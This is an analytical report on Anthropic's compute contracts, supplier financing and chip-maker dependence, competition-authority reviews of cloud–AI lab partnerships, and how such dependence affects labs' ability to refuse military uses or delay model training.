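Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the software that assigns each job to a chip and a cloud. Anthropic says that the software took years of heavy investment, and that it lowers the company's costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. A lab that uses only one type of chip avoids that expense, but it can't move its work when another supplier has spare capacity or a better price.

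Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed contracts with a new supplier, SpaceX, for up to $120.5 billion of computing on Nvidia GPUs through 2029. SpaceX is also a direct competitor. Cape Fear Advisors report that either side can cancel the contracts. That protects Anthropic if demand falls, but SpaceX could also take the capacity back for Grok.

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic wants to rely less on cloud providers. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and places them in data centres that other companies build and run for it. The first data centre opened in 2026. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases, excluding interest.

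Anthropic would gain control over which chips go into a building and would stop paying a cloud company's margin on them. It would still own very little. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about a hundredth of what Alphabet spent in the third quarter alone. Anthropic's strategy is to commit to buildings early and choose most of the chips later.

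The risk is that the chip leases last five years, while some agreements for power and buildings last twenty. Some of these also require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the capacity, and to cover uncapped fuel costs. If a new type of chip needs a different sort of building, or if Anthropic needs fewer chips, it will still be paying for the old site.

Anthropic Direct also leaves Anthropic dependent on Google's chip designs. Parekh puts the commitments tied to TPUs at roughly $400 billion. Anthropic can run TPUs outside Google's data centres, but it will still need either the next generation of TPUs or a costly redesign of its models.

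### How much has Anthropic promised to pay?

On the day of the prospectus, Forlini put Anthropic's total compute commitments at $542–567 billion. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put them at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic left its own total blank until November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the total was $900.9 billion by the second amendment.

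| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026–27, plus an estimated $125–150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028–31 |
| Roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Close to the sum of $265.6 billion of purchases and $321.4 billion of leases not yet begun at 30 June, and about $245 billion added later |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases, without the estimate for TPUs in 2028–31 |

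The lower figure, $417 billion, appears to leave out most of the leases, because it matches Anthropic's description of its purchase contracts. Anthropic took on most of its obligations during 2026, so Forlini must be wrong to say that it signed for that sum on 31 December 2025. Global Data Center Hub reports only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of unstarted leases at that date.

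The three parts of the higher figure add up to $832 billion, though some overlap. Anthropic's own total is the best to use. Adding the estimated TPU capacity would take it past $1 trillion.

About half of the $900.9 billion is due before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Of the total, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from 30 September 2026.

### What happens if revenue falls?

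In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute. A year later it spent 55% of its revenue, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), because sales had grown faster than the cost of capacity it had already ordered. If sales fall, that cost will take up a larger share of revenue.

In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Its operating profit was about $1.0 billion, so its other costs were about $5.0 billion. Suppose that revenue had been a third lower and all the costs had stayed the same:

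| Second quarter of 2026, $ billion | Actual | Revenue a third lower |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 7.7 |
| Compute | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 2.07 | 1.38 |
| Left after compute | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Operating result | +1.0 | −2.9 |

Anthropic would still earn more than it spends on compute, but would no longer cover its staff and other expenses. Such a fall could happen at short notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no warning. At the end of June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services.

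Anthropic's margin had already narrowed by the third quarter. Revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts compute at $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% a quarter earlier. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

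Anthropic could let its expensive short-term rentals lapse, which makes its compute bill more flexible than the example assumes. If revenue fell by a third from the third-quarter level, to $11.3 billion, ending those rentals would leave a compute bill of about $4.9 billion. The ratio of revenue to compute spending would then be better than before the fall.

That escape shrinks as the long contracts begin. The $70.7 billion Anthropic owes over the next year is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, its commitments average about $117 billion a year, or 1.7 times that annual revenue. Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing to meet obligations it has already signed.

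It has enough money to survive a bad year or two. Sean counts $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, which it would expect to beat nine times out of ten. But its commitments have multiplied since then, and a forecast made during a compute shortage may not hold once the shortage ends.

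### Do several suppliers mean bargaining power?

SemiAnalysis's *TPUv7* (2025) estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before installing any of Google's TPUs, because the threat of losing OpenAI to Google led Nvidia to offer better terms. SemiAnalysis regarded Nvidia's investments in AI labs as a form of discount that let Nvidia keep its list prices high.

A saving of about 30% is plausible if Nvidia's investment is counted as a discount. Under the letter of intent, Nvidia would have invested $10 billion for each gigawatt, or 29% of the roughly $35 billion that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said it makes in sales per gigawatt. But Nvidia gets shares in return, so the investment isn't a pure discount, and Nvidia later agreed to invest $30 billion, not $100 billion. The estimate is good evidence that competition between chip makers helped OpenAI, but OpenAI probably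 saved less than 30% in the end.

Anthropic's contracts suggest that a lab has the most bargaining power before it signs. By Sean's count, Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft about $45 billion. If it uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable. However, Anthropic can leave the three cloud deals if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, and it can cancel parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft doesn't deliver.

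A company with many suppliers can still depend on a few chip designers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together account for only 31% of the $895.4 billion in commitments that Anthropic reported in its first amendment. Yet roughly $400 billion of its commitments involve Google's TPUs, and SpaceX and several smaller clouds supply Nvidia's GPUs. Using many clouds helps Anthropic if one raises its prices or runs late, but helps much less if Google or Nvidia does.

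Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", and that they may use what they learn from serving it to compete with it. The first risk has not been the main problem so far, since Google's own researchers complained in 2026 of losing chips to customers. It would become more serious when contracts come up for renewal, or if a supplier could gain more from using its chips for its own model than from renting them out. The second risk is harder to observe, but a cloud company can see how much capacity a lab orders and when, and could infer from a large order that the lab is preparing a new model.

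For now, the shortage of compute weakens the labs' bargaining position more than having several suppliers strengthens it. Anthropic says it has consistently had more demand than compute, and it paid high prices for rentals in the third quarter because it was short. In a glut, having several suppliers would give Anthropic more bargaining power, but its minimum payments would keep it from benefiting fully from lower prices.

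### Suppliers that finance their customers

Critics call many of these deals circular, because suppliers provide the money that labs use to buy from them. One example is Anthropic's $35 billion contract with Lambda, a cloud company. Augment's *Anthropic Signs $35B Cloud Deal With Lambda* points out that Nvidia owns part of Lambda, holds the lease on the building and supplies the chips inside it.

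Broadcom's deal with Anthropic is larger and more direct. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes (promises to pay later) instead of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. The interest is added to the debt each quarter instead of coming due in cash. At 9%, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Google and Amazon have also promised Anthropic money in stages. Google can make $30 billion depend on revenue targets, while Amazon's funding depends partly on how much capacity Anthropic takes.

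Such funding risks making demand look stronger than it is and concentrating the losses if demand fails. Broadcom records rent from Anthropic but receives notes for some of it. Forkast reports that separate companies have borrowed $71 billion to buy chips for Anthropic to lease, and that Broadcom has guaranteed part of the chips' future value for some of the lenders. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could lose a customer and the money it was owed, and have to pay out on the guarantee at the same time.

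Outsiders can't easily measure this exposure. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) compares Anthropic's prospectus with the 2026 filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides name each other in only four of 18 relationships. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differ by $15.7 billion.

Defenders of supplier finance reply to the critics that it is dangerous only if the final customers don't exist. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly from businesses that pay for what they use. Mowshowitz adds that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so investors' money had paid for very little of its spending. Lending also makes sense for suppliers, because they know what the chips are worth, want to secure a large customer, and can carry a debt that would strain a young company.

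This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic's past sales were illusory. It is less convincing about the future, because Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has ever earned, and the notes and leases defer much of the cost to later years. It is even less convincing for OpenAI, whose revenue covered less than half of its adjusted costs in the third quarter. OpenAI's customers are real too, but they currently don't pay enough to support the capacity it uses, let alone the capacity it has ordered.

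## What does dependence on large technology companies mean for competition and safety?

OpenAI and Anthropic run on chips that other companies own. The owners could use this to decide which labs can compete, or to influence what the labs do about safety. Competition authorities have studied their partnerships with the labs closely but have intervened in almost none of them. There is less evidence about safety, and it suggests that dependence has limited the labs less than critics feared.

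### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Google alone had about 25%, equivalent to 5 million Nvidia H100 chips (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

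The pattern of use is quite different. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (million H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but its lab, DeepMind, probably had no more than OpenAI did. About half of Google's AI compute went to its cloud business, and DeepMind shared the other half with products such as recommendation systems. Google can move chips back to DeepMind when contracts allow, an option that OpenAI doesn't have.

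Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 15–20% of the world's working AI compute, and that all five developers combined use less than half. These figures exclude the chips that cloud companies use to run the labs' models for cloud customers. Including those chips might raise each lab's total by about a quarter.

The labs' share of the world's computing power is growing. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If two labs started with 20% and their share kept growing by a third each year, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Cloud companies would then depend heavily on the labs too. But the labs could no longer grow by outbidding other users, and would have to wait for chip makers to produce more.

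Chip ownership figures will also become less useful for judging who has power over the labs. Epoch AI counts every TPU as Google's, but plans to revisit this because outside customers now buy them. Google's share could fall while the buyers still depend on its designs.

### The American study and the search case

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about their partnerships. Its staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The cloud companies had received shares in the labs and part of their revenue. Some could also consult the labs' managers, learn of important decisions early, or use the labs' intellectual property. The labs got discounted computing, but had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. Documents showed that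 some of the companies had considered whether the cloud partner might eventually buy the lab outright.

The staff named three risks: a cloud company might limit compute for labs other than its partner, a lab might find it too expensive to leave its cloud company, and a cloud company might use what it learned from a lab to build competing products. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Their documents ended in September 2024, before Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI. Since then, the risk of lock-in has shrunk because both labs have added suppliers. The risk that a supplier will use a lab's information to compete with it has probably grown, since more companies now see part of each lab's work.

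Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said that such partnerships could lock labs in and deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) supported the report only in part and stressed how much AI could do for economic growth. Ferguson replaced Khan as chair three days later. The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that the FTC was questioning Microsoft's competitors about its cloud and AI products. That investigation focuses more on how Microsoft sells its software than on its stake in OpenAI.

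The US came closest to breaking up an AI partnership during its antitrust case over Google's search business. After a federal court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that losing Google's money would weaken a competitor to Google. The department dropped the demand in March 2025 because a forced sale might have unintended effects on a changing industry, and asked instead for advance notice of future investments. In September 2025 the court let Google keep its stakes but barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

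Anthropic's objection points to a difficulty for regulators. A ban on investments by cloud companies would make labs more independent, but it would also remove some of the money that lets them compete with those companies.

### Three British decisions

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a partnership as a merger only if one company gains enough control over the other and the business is large enough in Britain. The lowest level of control is material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy. The next is de facto control, the ability to decide that policy in practice.

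| Partnership | Decision | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Too little business in the UK |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | No move from material influence to de facto control |

*Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (CMA, 2024) did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK sales were below the £70 million threshold and the CMA found no UK market in which the two companies together had a 25% share. That reasoning would be unlikely to protect a similar deal today. The threshold is now £100 million, which Anthropic would have passed in the first half of 2026 alone if even 1% of its sales were British.

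The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) examines the relationship in more detail. Google had non-voting shares, no board seat and consultation rights that other investors also had. Anthropic bought most of its compute from Amazon. The CMA also read internal documents and found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests. This is some of the best evidence that a lab can accept investment from a large technology company without coming under its control, but it dates from before Anthropic signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

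OpenAI's was a closer case. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and the time limit for reviewing that step had passed, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but not control, largely because OpenAI had begun to get compute elsewhere. It added that its lack of jurisdiction did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

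In 2026 the CMA turned from the partnerships to the companies' wider market power. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* had recommended in July 2025 that the agency consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud computing, which would let it impose rules on them. On 31 March 2026 the CMA decided not to open investigations into that status for now (Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*). Tech Policy Press reports that it accepted non-binding promises from both companies on the fees for moving data out of their clouds and on making their services work with others. Lower fees help ordinary customers switch, but they do little for a lab that must pay for a minimum amount of capacity whether or not it leaves.

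The CMA opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, and in October its *Proposed decision* (2026) proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in that area. Ingham (2026) reports in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* that the CMA is examining how Microsoft bundles its products and treats rivals to its Copilot assistant. Rules on bundling could help OpenAI and Anthropic sell to offices that already use Microsoft's software.

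### The European Commission

EU merger law applies when one company gains lasting control of another. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained such control of OpenAI, but then asked about their exclusivity terms under ordinary competition law. In November 2025, the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which would subject them to extra obligations. It aimed to finish in about a year.

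The Commission has moved faster on distribution. Meta barred other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service from January 2026, but kept its own assistant there. In February the Commission told Meta that the ban appeared to break competition law and that the Commission intended to order a temporary halt to it. The case is a clearer example of foreclosure than anything authorities have found in cloud computing. Meta doesn't sell compute to the companies it shut out, so it had no large customer to lose.

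### How could a partner put pressure on a lab?

A lab has safety leverage if it can slow down, refuse certain uses of its models, or influence rules and rivals for the sake of safety, and still survive. A partner could weaken that leverage through votes, supply, price or information.

Anthropic has limited its strategic partners' **voting power** more firmly than their other means of influence. The partners hold most of the Class N shares, which normally carry no votes. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company and generally elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders receives a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Class N shares usually gain votes if a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer, but even someone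 who bought all of them could not outvote the founders.

This protects the founders' control more than it protects safety. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If the founders chose growth over caution, outside shareholders could not stop them, and the trust might not be able to either.

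OpenAI's history shows that a partner can have a lot of influence over a lab without any board votes. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman without warning Microsoft, which had no board seat. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within four days. The board had said he was not consistently candid, so this wasn't a straightforward dispute about safety. But even with full legal authority, the board could not keep Altman out once Microsoft had offered to hire the staff.

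The most obvious way a cloud company could put pressure on a lab is through supply, by delivering capacity late or refusing to renew a contract. Long contracts and several suppliers give a lab some protection, though SpaceX can cancel its contracts with Anthropic.

A partner's financial terms can influence a lab's safety decisions even if the partner never mentions safety. Some of Google's promised funding for Anthropic can depend on revenue targets. If Anthropic held back a product it considered dangerous and missed a target as a result, it could lose money it had planned to spend. A long-term contract fixes many prices, but it doesn't remove this incentive to keep growing.

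**Information** is the hardest channel to close. FTC staff found that cloud partners could see data on the labs' model performance and infrastructure needs, and that some contracts let partners and labs place engineers with each other. A partner might use this information to time its own releases. Using several suppliers limits what each one sees. Amazon also has the right to hear first about any possible change of control at Anthropic and to make a counteroffer (CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*), though the founders' votes make a takeover unlikely while they remain in charge.

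### What happened to DeepMind's independence?

DeepMind is an example of a lab that sought more independence after becoming part of a full-stack company. Google bought it in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board. DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined lab.

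After the August 2026 reorganisation, Hassabis stayed on as chair, and his successor, Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The Business Times describes the change as a further erosion of DeepMind's autonomy and reports that some teams were moving from DeepMind to other parts of Google.

A division can't stay independent if its parent doesn't want it to. DeepMind had famous founders and scientific prestige, but neither gave it a legal right to refuse. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, has rights under the company's charter.

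It is harder to say whether any of this made DeepMind's models less safe. Google reorganised the lab to sell more products and catch up with its rivals, and there is no public record that it overruled DeepMind on a particular safety decision. The 2023 merger gave Hassabis authority over more of Google's AI research. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. An independent DeepMind might have resisted that decision, although Hassabis co-wrote the article defending the new policy.

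### Who can afford to refuse?

People who favour independence argue that a standalone lab can turn down a customer or a use, while a division has to follow its parent's orders. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the main test of this argument. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

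Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, first announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors, so that ban could have cut Anthropic off from most of its compute. The formal designation was narrower and covered the use of Claude in military contracts. The three companies kept offering Claude to other customers, and Microsoft supported Anthropic in court.

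Anthropic's suppliers therefore helped it withstand the pressure, though they had money at stake as well as principles. The episode also showed that a standalone lab is more vulnerable to such pressure than a full-stack company, because a government can threaten the lab through its suppliers and the lab has no data centres of its own to fall back on.

The courts have since divided. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, 2026). According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability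 to influence its own models was a security risk. If other courts follow that reasoning, a lab could lose government work solely because it keeps the ability to restrict how the military uses its models.

Anthropic's revenue kept growing after the refusal. But independence doesn't guarantee that a lab will refuse. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, saying that it included similar limits. Large companies also sometimes turn down military work, as Google did in 2018 when it declined to renew a contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its employees protested. The views of a company's leaders and staff seem to influence these decisions at least as much as who owns it.

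### Who can afford to slow down?

The argument for having a rich parent company is that it can pay its bills while a model is delayed, whereas a lab with large compute commitments has to keep selling. Google's other businesses kept growing during its 2026 slump, which supports the first half of that argument. Google could presumably have delayed a model for safety at a similar cost, but there is little sign that it wanted to, since Brin was urging staff to move faster.

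Dario Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match its developers' intentions). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

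Only a month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone, except by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He also reported a warning in the prospectus that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its research. The delay shows that a lab with large fixed costs can still choose to wait, at least briefly.

A six-week delay costs less than those bills suggest. Anthropic has more demand than compute, so it can use chips meant for training to serve paying customers. The pause on releases could cost more, because new models bring in much of the industry's revenue growth. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, its commitments from late 2027 would far exceed what it earned. It could cover the gap from savings for a time, but a pause of several years would require new funding or easier contract terms, and its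 suppliers would then have much more influence over when the pause ended.

The benefit of the delay may also be small. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, modelled it in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly one day for every two to three weeks of waiting. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' training continue during the delay. The delay could achieve more if it led other developers to wait as well, or if Anthropic used the time to fix a serious flaw in its next model.
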